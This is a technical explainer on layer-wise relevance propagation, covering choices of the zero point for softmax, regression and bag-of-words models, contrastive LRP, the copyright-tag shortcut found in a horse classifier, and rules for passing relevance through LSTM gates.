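| A and B tie | ln(0.40 / 0.35), the score difference | 0.13 |
| A is as likely as B and C together | ln(0.40 / 0.60), the log-odds of A | −0.41 |
| A, B and C are equally likely | ln 3 minus the entropy | 0.02 |

The network returns A. If the zero point is a tie with B, the relevances add up to a positive number, which is consistent with choosing A. If the zero point is a probability of one half, they add up to a negative number, because A's probability is below one half.

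Entropy, −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, is the usual measure of uncertainty over several outcomes, and it is largest when all of them are equally likely. The last row therefore matches the literal meaning of "maximal uncertainty". The quantity in that row stays the same if A and B swap probabilities, so decomposing it can explain only how sure the network is, not why it chose A.

The reason for measuring from the decision boundary was that the answer changes there. With several classes, the answer changes where the two leading classes tie, so the tie is the closest counterpart to the two-class boundary. Log-odds instead show whether a class is more likely than not. With 1,000 equally likely classes, each has log-odds of about −6.9, so there would appear to be strong evidence against every class even if the network had no information from the image.

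### Explaining the log-odds

The log-odds can be written entirely in terms of score differences. Dividing pₜ by 1 − pₜ cancels the common divisor of the softmax, which leaves

ln(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)) = −ln Σₖ exp(−(zₜ − zₖ))

with the sum now running over the rivals of t only. The right-hand side is a soft minimum of the differences zₜ − zₖ. It is close to the smallest difference when one rival is far ahead of the others, and lower when several rivals are close together. In the example, A leads B by 0.13 and C by 0.47, yet the soft minimum is −0.41, because two rivals that each trail A are together more likely than A.

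The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) presents this formula as two extra layers on top of the network and credits the idea to an earlier work, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The first extra layer computes the differences, using the weights of class t minus those of each rival, so the same weights added to every class cancel. The second takes the soft minimum.

The review illustrates the effect with a photograph that contains a passenger car and a locomotive. When LRP starts from the score for "passenger car", both vehicles receive positive relevance. When it starts from the log-odds, with the same network and photograph, the locomotive's relevance turns negative, because the locomotive is evidence for a rival class.

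Users also need a rule for the soft minimum. Its derivative with respect to the difference zₜ − zₖ is pₖ / (1 − pₜ), so the most likely rivals get the most weight. When A is the target class, the derivative is 0.58 for B and 0.42 for C. Multiplying each difference by its derivative gives 0.08 and 0.20. Their unrounded sum is 0.27, but the log-odds are −0.41. The remaining −0.68 depends on how evenly the rivals share the probability not assigned to A, and it behaves like a bias.

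Splitting −0.41 between the two differences in the proportions 0.58 and 0.42 would give both negative relevance, even though both are positive. The basic rule would then reverse the signs further down, so that activations favouring A over B would count against A. Using the log-odds solves the problem of the common weights, but it divides the total cleanly among the inputs only if one rival dominates.

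### Contrastive versions of LRP

Other researchers compare heatmaps instead of changing the quantity to be explained. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) first applied ordinary LRP to three trained image networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, using the zᴮ rule in the first layer and α = 1, β = 0 in the layers above. For each image, the heatmaps for the three most likely classes were almost identical to each other and to a heatmap for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred.

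Gu and colleagues attribute the similarity between explanations of different classes to the active neurons and the positions that win in max-pooling, since both are the same for every class. This can explain where relevance can go, but not why each place gets nearly the same amount for every class. Repeated averaging under rules with only positive fractions explains that better.

Their remedy, contrastive LRP, computes a second heatmap for an opposite concept, such as "not a zebra", subtracts it from the target class's heatmap, and sets all negative results to zero. They construct the opposite concept either by dividing the target's score evenly among all the other classes and propagating it from there, or by keeping the target class but reversing the sign of its weights in the last layer.

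In photographs of zebras and elephants together, ordinary LRP marked both animals whichever class it was explaining, while the two contrastive versions marked only the animal of that class. The heatmaps for similar classes remained similar.

In the example with two tied classes, the first version subtracts B's relevances (1, 2) from A's (2, 1) and gets (1, −1), which decomposes the score difference. Setting the negative value to zero then removes the evidence against A and leaves (1, 0), so the relevances add up to 1 even though the classifier is undecided.

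The agreement with the score difference also depends on the two classes being tied. If B's weights were (2, 4), its score would be 6 and B would win with a probability of 0.95. The method would still start B's relevance at A's score of 3 and divide it into 1 and 2, so the result would again be (1, 0), whereas the score difference decomposes into (0, −3). Contrastive LRP can therefore show where two classes rely on different evidence, but not which class has the higher score.

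The second version uses only the target class, separating the activations that raise its score from those that lower it. This requires a rule that treats positive and negative contributions differently. Under the basic rule, the result would always be zero, because reversing the sign of every weight leaves the proportions unchanged.

Gu and colleagues also tested the methods on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced a patch of 9 by 9 pixels around the most relevant pixel with average values and recorded how far the score of the correct class fell:

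| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Ordinary LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Contrastive LRP did better than ordinary LRP on both networks, but only slightly on VGG16, where Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, did best. Gu and colleagues describe Guided Backpropagation as insensitive to the class, so its top result suggests that this test is weak evidence about differences between classes. The test measures the fall of only one score, and under softmax the patch might have lowered the rival classes' scores just as much. Their test of whether the most relevant pixels lie inside the box around the labelled object is more informative, and both contrastive versions did consistently better on it than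 ordinary LRP.

*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) weights the rivals by their probabilities. It starts propagation from the derivatives of the target's probability with respect to all the scores: pₜ(1 − pₜ) for the target and −pₜpₖ for each rival. For A in the three-class example, these are 0.24, −0.14 and −0.10. These derivatives always add up to zero, so a confident prediction and a tie have the same total relevance. The heatmap shows the balance of evidence between the target and its rivals, and no longer divides a quantity measured from the decision boundary.

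### Two candidate tokens in a language model

A language model chooses its next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of many thousands. Someone investigating an error usually wants to know why the model chose one token instead of a better one. To find out, they can explain the difference between the two tokens' scores, with a tie between the tokens as the zero point.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such differences to study errors on four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, multi-step agent tasks, mathematics and programming. The prompts for the agent tasks averaged 12,374 tokens. The errors came from small models in the open Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. To propagate the difference back to the prompt, Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, the type of network behind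 current language models.

Finding a suitable pair of tokens took much of the work. Four language models each proposed the earliest token at which an answer went wrong, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two models agreed. Replacing that token with the alternative had to put the answer back on a correct course. The wrong token's score also had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.

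Only about 21 percent of the 926 collected errors, roughly 196, met all these conditions. Each has an identifiable turning point where the model favored the wrong token by a clear margin, so the results may not extend to mistakes that build up gradually or to near-ties.

In one case, a user asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The 0.6-billion-parameter model was about to write a comma where "and" would have been correct. The word "commas" in the instruction should have received negative relevance, which favours "and", but it received none. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its relevance was clearly negative. Tan and colleagues classify the smaller model's error as giving too little weight to a relevant token, the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

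For most of the selected errors in instruction following, agent tasks and programming, they judged that the heatmap over the prompt was enough to show the problem. Some others required tracing relevance between layers. In one, the model had finished repeating a request and should have opened a pair of angle brackets, but it wrote "First" with a lead of 5.25. The heatmap showed strong evidence on both sides. The trace showed that the brackets had more support in layer 16, before later layers added more for "First". In mathematics, a substantial fraction of the errors remained unexplained even with such traces.

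These categories rest on manual judgement, which two authors checked independently. An intervention gives firmer support, because masking an average of about two of the most relevant tokens was enough to stop the model from predicting the wrong token.

Tan and colleagues also applied the same token pairs to larger models, which mostly preferred the correct token and had more negative total relevance. They take this as evidence that scaling brings genuine improvement. But if relevances add up to the score difference, their total must fall whenever the difference falls, whatever the reason for the improvement. AttnLRP conserves relevance only approximately, and the heatmaps leave out special tokens such as the start-of-sequence marker, so the total follows the score difference only loosely.

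Where relevance changed is more informative. Relevance on the instruction itself was not negative in the smallest model but was clearly negative in the larger ones. For errors that the larger models failed to correct, the distribution of relevance over the prompt hardly changed. Across training checkpoints of another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, the largest shifts in relevance came early in supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), mainly on the task description and the answer written so far.

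### Regression and the choice of a reference value

A regression model predicts a quantity, such as a price or a temperature, and no value of that quantity corresponds to maximal uncertainty. If a model forecasts 0 °C, LRP divides a total relevance of 0 among the inputs, but if the same forecast is expressed in kelvin, the total is 273.15.

Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, argue that the user should choose the reference value as part of the question. Someone might ask why an item costs 1,200 dollars instead of its usual 1,000. If ỹ is the reference value, the function to explain becomes

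g(x) = f(x) − ỹ

and the relevances keep the unit of the prediction, here dollars.

Their main example is an auction with bids of 1,100 and 900, in which the item sells for the higher bid. If the price is measured from zero, both bidders share responsibility for it, and Shapley values give them 650 and 450. If the seller would have refused any price up to 1,000, the seller's gain is 100, and only the higher bidder contributed to it.

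If this were turned into a two-way classification, "above 1,000" or "not above 1,000", the relevances would no longer be reliable amounts of money. Letzgus and colleagues point out that many functions cross 1,000 at the same place, including the squared price divided by 1,000. These functions would all give the same classification, even though their values differ elsewhere.

Subtracting 1,000 from the network's last bias doesn't solve the problem either. The small ReLU network for the maximum of two positive numbers halves the sum of three activations, one for the total of the bids and two for the difference between them, one in each direction. Here the activations are 2,000, 200 and 0. With α = 1 and β = 0, LRP also gives the bidders 650 and 450. Changing the last bias doesn't change the activations, so the bidders' shares stay in the same proportion.

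Letzgus and colleagues therefore rewrite the end of the network. They lower all activations by the same amount, but never below zero, until the output equals the reference value. In the auction this amount is 100, which gives reference activations of 1,900, 100 and 0. The first two neurons are each 100 above their reference, so each accounts for half of the gain. Previously, the first neuron accounted for 91 percent of the price.

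A second step replaces each neuron, minus its reference activation ã, with three ordinary ReLU neurons that compute the same function:

max(0, z) − ã = max(0, z − ã) + max(0, −z) − max(0, ã − z)

Applying α = 1, β = 0 to the rewritten auction network gives the first bidder 77.5 and the second 22.5. This is closer to 100 and 0 than the 59 and 41 that the original proportions would give, but the second bidder still gets credit for a gain to which their bid contributed nothing.

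This remedy works only because some LRP rules depend on how a network computes its function. That dependence is otherwise a weakness of LRP, but here it lets the reference value affect the explanation. The basic rule does not have it. It equals gradient times input, so it gives the bidders 1,100 and 0 before and after the rewriting, and the bias gets −1,000.

The rewriting requires a ReLU layer followed by a linear output, and each output needs its own version. As an alternative, Letzgus and colleagues train a second network to reproduce g(x) over a relevant range of values. This takes more computation, and the second network might not rely on the same accidental features as the original. They tested both approaches on five data sets with 4 to 13 inputs, using Shapley values as the standard, and report that both came substantially closer to those values than shifting or rescaling the original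 relevances did.

A reference value still doesn't determine a reference input. The auction price is 1,000 if the first bidder offers 1,000 and the second 900, but also if these bids are swapped. The actual auction differs from the original case only in having a higher first bid, but it differs from the swapped case in having both a higher first bid and a lower second bid.

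## How are bag-of-words models explained?

In a bag-of-words model, an input of zero means that the word does not occur. A document without words consists only of zeros, and a linear classifier gives it a score equal to the bias. These models therefore have a natural blank input, but the classifier's prediction for it is maximally uncertain only if the bias is zero.

### Word weights and missing words

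A bag-of-words classifier for text starts from a fixed vocabulary. It represents a document by one number xᵢ for each vocabulary word, which is larger the more often the word occurs. If the classifier is linear, the relevance of word i is again its term wᵢxᵢ plus a share of the bias. Suppose a classifier for posts about space has a vocabulary of three words and a bias of −0.6. A post contains "orbit" and "the", but not "doctor":

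| Word | Value | Weight | Term | Relevance, bias shared by all three | Relevance, bias shared by the two present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| orbit | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| the | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | −0.14 | −0.24 |
| doctor | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 1.66 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

If all three words share the bias, "doctor" gets a relevance of −0.2 even though it doesn't occur in the post. Its weight doesn't affect this value, and a missing word with a weight of +1.5 would also get −0.2. Compared with an average post, the absence of "doctor" is weak evidence for space, but neither version shows this because the word's term is zero.

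Bach and colleagues divide the bias among all the words in the vocabulary. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, by Arras, Horn and colleagues, divides it only among the words that occur in the text. Their vocabulary had 70,631 words, so for a post with 200 different words, dividing the bias among the whole vocabulary would give 99.7 percent of it to words that are not in the post and cannot be highlighted. Dividing it among only the words present avoids this, but makes a word's relevance depend on how many different words the post contains. A bias of −0.6 lowers each word's relevance by 0.003 if there are 200 different words, and by 0.06 if there are ten.

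### From a photograph to a score

Images don't come divided into words, so an image classifier of this kind first has to construct a vocabulary. Bach and colleagues describe a procedure that many such classifiers share:

1. Compute local descriptors. A local descriptor is a list of numbers that summarises a small region of the image. A common type, SIFT, records how strongly the brightness changes in different directions.
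2. Choose the visual words. This happens once, during training. One method groups the descriptors from many images by similarity and takes the centre of each group as a visual word.
3. Map and pool. A mapping m_d(l) measures how well descriptor l matches visual word d. Pooling combines the matches of all descriptors into one value x_d, for example their average or their maximum.
4. Compute the score. A support vector machine compares the pooled values x with those of stored training images.

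The score in the last step is

f(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

Here xᵢ is a stored training image, called a support vector, and yᵢ is +1 if the image contains the object and −1 if it does not. Training determines the weights αᵢ and the bias. The kernel k measures how similar two images are.

Pooling discards the positions of the descriptors. Two images with the same descriptors in different places have the same score.

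### From the score back to the pixels

LRP goes through the same stages in reverse. The first step divides the score among the visual words, and how to do this depends on the kernel. Some kernels are a sum with one term per visual word. An example is the histogram intersection kernel, which adds up the smaller of the two values for each visual word:

k(xᵢ, x) = Σ_d min(xᵢ_d, x_d)

The score then also splits into one part per visual word, and with V visual words the relevance of each is

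R_d = b/V + Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ min(xᵢ_d, x_d)

These relevances add up to the score exactly. Take a car classifier with three visual words, a bias of 0.6, and two support vectors with weights of 10, one a photograph of a car and the other a photograph without one:

| Visual word | Image | Car | No car | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel rim | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 · (0.5 − 0.1) + 0.2 = 4.2 |
| Leaf | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 10 · (0.1 − 0.4) + 0.2 = −2.8 |
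| Window | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 · (0 − 0) + 0.2 = 0.2 |

The score is 1.6. A visual word with a value of zero receives only its share of the bias, so the relevance that doesn't come from the bias measures the difference from an empty image. An empty image scores 0.6, which already means "car".

Other kernels do not split in this way. The χ² kernel, which worked well in several image-classification tasks, is

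k(xᵢ, x) = exp(−σ Σ_d (xᵢ_d − x_d)² / (xᵢ_d + x_d))

where σ is a positive constant. The exponential turns the sum into a product, so a visual word's effect on the similarity depends on all the others. For such kernels, Bach and colleagues use the Taylor-type decomposition around a root point x₀:

R_d = (x_d − x₀_d) · Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ ∂k(xᵢ, x₀)/∂x_d

This version of the method measures relevance from a particular undecided state, but that state is a list of visual-word values, and there may be no photograph with those values. The relevances also add up to the score only approximately.

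The second step passes each visual word's relevance to the descriptors, in proportion to how well they match it. If pooling takes the average, descriptor l receives

R_l = Σ_d R_d · m_d(l) / Σ_l′ m_d(l′)

Suppose the image has two descriptors. The first matches "wheel rim" with 0.8 and "leaf" with 0.2, and the second matches them with 0.4 and 0.6, which gives the averages of 0.6 and 0.4 in the table. The first descriptor gets two thirds of the 4.2 and a quarter of the −2.8, or 2.1 in total. The second gets the rest, −0.7. (The 0.2 for "window" is still missing.)

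The division of relevance should depend on the type of pooling. Some models raise the matches to a power p before averaging, which gives large matches more influence. Bach and colleagues divide the relevance in proportion to these powers. With p = 2, the first descriptor's share of the "wheel rim" relevance would rise from 67 to 80 percent. With max-pooling, the best match gets all the relevance.

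In the last step, Bach and colleagues divide each descriptor's relevance equally among the pixels it covers, making no assumption about which pixels mattered most. A pixel's relevance is the sum of its shares from all the descriptors that cover it. Because each descriptor's shares are equal, the heatmap can't show details much smaller than the area a descriptor covers.

### Why missing visual words spread their relevance evenly

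The formula for the second step fails for "window" because no descriptor matches it, which makes the fraction zero divided by zero. Bach and colleagues divide the relevance of such a visual word equally among all descriptors. In the example, each descriptor gets 0.1. Their relevances become 2.2 and −0.6, which again add up to 1.6.

Dropping the relevance would break conservation. With the histogram intersection kernel, only a share of the bias would be lost, but with the χ² kernel, a missing visual word can affect the score. If "window" has a value of 0.4 in a support vector and 0 in the image, the sum in the exponent grows by (0.4 − 0)² / (0.4 + 0) = 0.4. With σ = 1, this lowers the similarity by about a third. If the support vector is a car, the missing windows lower the score for "car". The Taylor formula assigns relevance to them if the value of "window" at the root point is above zero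 and the score there changes with it.

Relevance from an absent feature belongs no more to one part of the image than to another. A person may know where the window of a car should be, but the classifier discarded all positions when it pooled the descriptors. Spreading this relevance evenly reflects that loss, but it also puts a faint tint over the whole heatmap, mixed with the evidence from what is there.

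### Polygons, circles and photographs

Bach and colleagues first tried the method on drawings of simple shapes, where they knew what a heatmap should look like. They trained a classifier on 102-by-102-pixel tiles. A tile was positive if it contained at least one polygon, with or without circles, and negative if it contained only circles or nothing. The classifier used SIFT descriptors of two sizes, with 128 visual words for each, and χ² kernels, so the first step backward from the prediction was a Taylor expansion.

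The heatmap for a larger test picture was an average of heatmaps for overlapping tiles. Polygons had positive relevance, circles had weakly negative relevance, and the empty background had relevance close to zero. The training labels recorded only whether a tile contained a polygon, so the heatmap located the shapes more finely than the labels did. The mapping in this model also jumps abruptly, because each descriptor counts only towards its four nearest visual words. The second step still worked because it uses the mapping's values, not its derivative.

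The larger descriptors were 36 pixels wide, and pixels just outside a shape took on its colour in the heatmap. The heatmap is therefore too coarse to show whether the classifier identified polygons by their corners or their straight edges. The result is also a single picture that Bach and colleagues judged by eye.

They then turned to photographs from PASCAL VOC 2009, a benchmark for recognising objects such as buses and cats. This classifier combined three kinds of descriptor, two based on SIFT with 1,024 visual words each and one based on colour with 512. It used histogram intersection kernels, which made the first step exact. The heatmaps suggested several habits of the classifiers:

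| Class | Observation |
|---|---|
| Person | Faces and hands had high relevance. Hair alone did not, as in a picture of a woman facing away. |
| Airplane | Blue sky seemed to count in favour, while the plane's tail consistently had negative relevance. |
| Cat | Fur had positive relevance, and so did wood and plaster with a similar texture and colour. |

Participants in the benchmark's workshops had suspected that classifiers used the sky to recognise airplanes. The heatmaps are consistent with this suspicion but do not confirm it, because Bach and colleagues did not replace the sky and measure the score again. They also did not explain the tails. The observations come from selected examples, and nobody counted how often they hold.

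A heatmap of a bag-of-words model is also easy to overinterpret because the arrangement of the relevant pixels comes from the photograph, not the classifier. The classifier only detects patches that are each typical of people, and it would return the same score if they were scattered over the image. Relevant pixels that form the outline of a face are therefore not evidence that it recognised a face.

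### Two text classifiers with the same accuracy

Text makes heatmaps easier to judge, because readers know what the words mean. Arras and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from twenty internet discussion groups, with 11,314 posts for training and 7,532 for testing. They compared a linear support vector machine with convolutional networks whose filters cover one, two or three consecutive words:

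| Model | Correct test posts |
|---|---|
| Bag-of-words support vector machine | 80.10% |
| Network, filters of one word | 79.79% |
| Network, filters of two words | 80.19% |
| Network, filters of three words | 79.75% |

The support vector machine and the network had nearly equal accuracies, but their heatmaps differed. When Arras and colleagues explained the support vector machine's score for medicine on a post about space, "the", "is" and "of" received large relevances, and "sickness", "mental" and "distress" counted against medicine. The network's relevance was concentrated on fewer, more meaningful words.

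Part of the reason lies in the word values. The support vector machine used TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's count in a post by a factor that is larger for rarer words. With N training posts, n of which contain the word, the factor was

1 + ln((1 + N) / (1 + n))

A word that appears in every post has a factor of 1, and a word that appears in ten posts has a factor of about 7.9. If "the" occurs twenty times in a post, its value is therefore 20, and the rare word must occur three times to exceed that. Arras and colleagues then rescale all the values in a post by the same amount. The bias may explain part of the odd result for "sickness", since a negative share of the bias can outweigh a word's small positive term, as it did for "the" in the three-word example. The heatmap's colours don't separate a word's own term from its share of the bias.

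Unlike the support vector machine, the network can also use words that never occurred in the training posts. Its input represents each word by 300 numbers from word2vec, a model trained on a large amount of other text to give related words similar numbers. For example, the network assigned relevance for space to the unseen word "weightlessness", which the support vector machine ignored.

Arras and colleagues then listed the words with the highest relevance anywhere in the test posts. For the space group, the network's list began with "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA", while the support vector machine's list included "pat", "henry" and "nicho". These are probably the names of people who posted there often. In the training posts, 79.1 percent of the 201 occurrences of "henry" were in the space group, and "nicho" occurred only there, in nine posts. "She" was among the top twenty words for medicine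 because one test post used it 18 times.

For a linear classifier, the term wᵢxᵢ is exactly what a word adds to the score, so a high relevance for "henry" correctly describes a classifier that uses the name. Arras and colleagues call such words spurious and conclude that the network is better suited to finding relevant words, but it would be a mistake to prefer a heatmap that hid the classifier's reliance on them. The test accuracy doesn't reveal this reliance either, because the test posts come from the same discussion groups, where the name may still be a useful clue.

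Arras and colleagues also compared LRP with sensitivity analysis on 1,165 posts about space, medicine and computer graphics. For the support vector machine, the two methods agreed on the most relevant word in 50.9 percent of the posts and on the top four in only 1.6 percent. For the network with two-word filters, the figures were 81.9 and 4.0 percent.

### A measure of explanatory power

To put a number on the difference between the models, Arras and colleagues turned the relevances of each post into a document vector, a list of numbers that summarises the post. For the support vector machine, this is simply the list of word relevances, with zeros for missing words. For the network, it is the sum of the word2vec vectors, each multiplied by the relevance of its word:

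d = Σₜ Rₜxₜ

Here t indexes the words in the post. A finer version multiplies each of the 300 numbers in xₜ by its own relevance before summing over the words.

They then classified half of the document vectors by looking at the most similar vectors in the other half and taking the most common topic among them. They repeated this for ten random splits and different numbers of neighbours. The explanatory power index is the best average accuracy. The idea is that good relevances pick out the words that carry the topic, so posts on the same topic end up close together. For the support vector machine and the network with two-word filters, the results were:

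| Words weighted by | Network vectors (300 numbers) | Support vector machine vectors (70,631 numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, finer version | 0.808 | – |
| Sensitivity analysis, finer version | 0.799 | – |
| LRP, one relevance per word | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Sensitivity analysis, one score per word | 0.777 | 0.784 |
| TF-IDF, without a trained classifier | 0.682 | 0.759 |

The network's best result, obtained with the finer version, is higher than the support vector machine's, but only at a significance level of 0.10. With one relevance per word, the support vector machine does better. The network's vectors are much more compact, which is a practical advantage.

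A more basic problem with the index is that document vectors can score well on it without explaining the predictions. Arras and colleagues computed the relevances for the class that each model had predicted, so the vectors contain information about the prediction. If a vector recorded only the predicted class and nothing about the words, its nearest neighbours would be posts with the same prediction, and the most common true topic among them would usually be the predicted one. Such vectors would score about 0.80, the accuracy of the models themselves.

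LRP's large lead over TF-IDF is hard to interpret because the TF-IDF vectors do not use the classifier's prediction. Sensitivity analysis does use it, so it is the fairer comparison, and LRP leads it by about one percentage point.

### Fisher vectors

Fisher vectors are a refinement of visual words. Instead of recording only how well descriptors match each visual word, they record how the descriptors differ from it. Training fits a set of bell-shaped distributions to the descriptors, and distribution k has a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ. Up to constants, a descriptor l adds two kinds of entry for each distribution:

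γₖ(l) · (l − μₖ)/σₖ and γₖ(l) · ((l − μₖ)²/σₖ² − 1)

where γₖ(l) measures how strongly l belongs to distribution k. The classifier on top is usually linear, so dividing its score among the entries is exact.

However, the entries can be negative, so the contributions of different descriptors can cancel. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) therefore used the epsilon rule with ε = 100 in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*. The amount of relevance this large stabiliser absorbs depends on the size of the entries. For one of the steps, they chose the value of ε by inspecting the heatmaps.

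The same paper also made the heatmaps sharper. A SIFT descriptor divides its region into 4 by 4 cells and records eight edge directions in each. Relevance can therefore go to the cell where a direction was recorded instead of the whole region, which makes the resolution 16 times finer. For a picture of a chair, the sharper heatmap showed that the classifier mostly used the chair itself, which was hard to see before. For a picture of a dog in the snow, it showed strong relevance on black pebbles that looked like eyes.

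### The copyright tag on the horses

The best-known discovery made with LRP concerns a Fisher-vector classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, an earlier edition of the benchmark, with 9,963 photographs. The 2016 paper compares it with a deep network using average precision, which is 100 percent if a classifier ranks every image with the object above every image without it. Over all twenty classes, the Fisher-vector classifier scored 60.0 percent and the network 72.1. For horses, their scores were almost equal, at 80.5 and 81.6.

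*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared the heatmaps of such a pair of classifiers. For one photograph of a horse, the network's relevance was on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's was mostly on a small line of text in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a copyright tag, which was distinctive of that class. No one had noticed this in the almost a decade that the benchmark had been in use.

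A heatmap alone could have been misleading here, so the researchers changed the photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's decision but barely affected the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, which the Fisher-vector classifier had recognised as a car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse". These tests show that the tag influenced the classifier's answer, and they don't depend on the propagation rules or the large stabiliser.

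To find out how often the classifier relied on the tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps of all the horse photographs by similarity, a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis. They identified four strategies. One used the horse and rider, one used hurdles and other surroundings of equestrian sport, and two used the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

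Their conclusion that the classifier would probably fail to detect horses in the real world seems too strong. Four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so a classifier that relied on the tag alone could not have reached an average precision of 80.5 percent. The benchmark overstated how well the classifier recognised horses, but these tests do not measure by how much.

The deep network also used a shortcut, which the researchers had missed when they looked through its heatmaps one by one. The network accepts only square images, so they had padded the photographs at the edges. When they grouped the heatmaps, they found that the network used this padding to recognise airplanes, whose pictures mostly have plain blue borders. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

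## How does relevance pass through an LSTM?

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a text one word at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read, so word order can affect its answer. A bag-of-words model gives "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same score because they contain the same words. The LSTM controls its memory by multiplying the outputs of neurons together, and the relevance rules for weighted sums don't cover these products. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) added a rule for them and tested it on film reviews.

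### The network unfolded in time

At step t, the LSTM receives word t as a list of numbers xₜ, together with its own output hₜ₋₁ from the previous step. From these it computes four weighted sums. The sigmoid function σ turns three of them into gates, which lie between 0 and 1:

iₜ = σ(Wᵢxₜ + Uᵢhₜ₋₁ + bᵢ)

kₜ = σ(Wₖxₜ + Uₖhₜ₋₁ + bₖ)

oₜ = σ(Wₒxₜ + Uₒhₜ₋₁ + bₒ)

The fourth becomes the signal, the new information that may enter the memory:

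sₜ = tanh(Wₛxₜ + Uₛhₜ₋₁ + bₛ)

The LSTM then updates its memory cell cₜ and computes its output hₜ:

cₜ = kₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · sₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

The input gate iₜ sets how much of the signal enters the memory, the forget gate kₜ sets how much of the old memory stays, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the memory reaches the output. (Most papers write fₜ for the forget gate, but f is the score here.) An LSTM usually has many memory cells, each with its own gates and signal. The memory and the output start at zero. After the last word, a linear layer turns the final output into one score per class.

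An LSTM uses the same weights at every step, so writing out one copy of its equations for each word turns it into a feedforward network. Each copy passes its memory and output to the next. A ten-word sentence gives ten copies, each taking in one word.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, divide the computation into three operations: weighted sums, products of a gate and a signal, and accumulation in the memory cell. The old memory plays the part of the signal in kₜ · cₜ₋₁, as does tanh(cₜ) in oₜ · tanh(cₜ). With the 2017 rule for products, relevance takes this route:

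1. The linear layer at the top divides the score among the neurons of the last output, using the epsilon rule (the basic rule with a stabiliser).
2. Each of these neurons passes its relevance to its memory cell. The output gate gets nothing.
3. The memory cell divides its relevance between the old memory and the new signal, in proportion to the two terms that it added up. The forget and input gates get nothing.
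4. The signal divides its share between the current word and the previous output, again using the epsilon rule.
5. The previous memory cell collects the relevance that reaches it directly and through the previous output, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until the first word.

A word's relevance is the sum over all the numbers that represent it.

### Dividing a product

The factors of a product, unlike the inputs to a weighted sum, do not make separate contributions. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 0.2, the product is 0.1, and setting either factor to zero removes all of it. Gradient times input would give each factor the whole 0.1, so the shares would total twice the product.

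In 2017, Arras and colleagues proposed giving everything to the signal:

R_gate = 0, R_signal = R_product

The reasoning is that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. Closing it shrinks the product, and a smaller product receives less relevance from the memory cell.

Other rules share the relevance between the two factors. One divides it in proportion to their values, a second uses their absolute values, and a third gives each factor half. Suppose a memory cell with a relevance of 2 has just computed

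0.9 · 1.0 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0

The term from the old memory gets 1.8 and the new term gets 0.2. The rules for products then divide these amounts further:

| Rule | Forget gate (0.9) | Old memory (1.0) | Input gate (0.5) | New signal (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| In proportion to value | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| In proportion to absolute value | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
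| Equal shares | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All four rules conserve relevance, but the proportional rule becomes erratic when the signal is negative. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.4, the divisor is their sum, 0.1, so the gate gets 5 times the product's relevance and the signal gets −4 times. If the product of −0.2 has a relevance of −0.2, the signal's relevance is +0.8, even though the signal made the product negative. In 2019 experiments, Arras and colleagues needed a stabiliser of 0.2 to keep this rule numerically stable, compared with 0.001 for the others.

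Software can apply the signal-takes-all rule with an ordinary gradient computation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves this for a single product by treating the gate as a constant, which makes its derivative zero. The derivative with respect to the signal is then the gate times the derivative with respect to the product. Multiplying this derivative by the signal gives the product's whole relevance.

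If the gate is not held constant, relevance doubles at every product. Ancona and colleagues used ordinary gradients for these products when they tested LRP on LSTMs, so Arras and colleagues consider those results inconclusive.

### The root-point argument

The 2019 chapter also justifies the signal-takes-all rule with deep Taylor decomposition, which expands each neuron's relevance around a point where it is zero. Let z_g and z_s be the totals that enter the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. With a constant factor C for the influence of the layers above, the product's relevance is

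R(z_g, z_s) = C · σ(z_g) · tanh(z_s)
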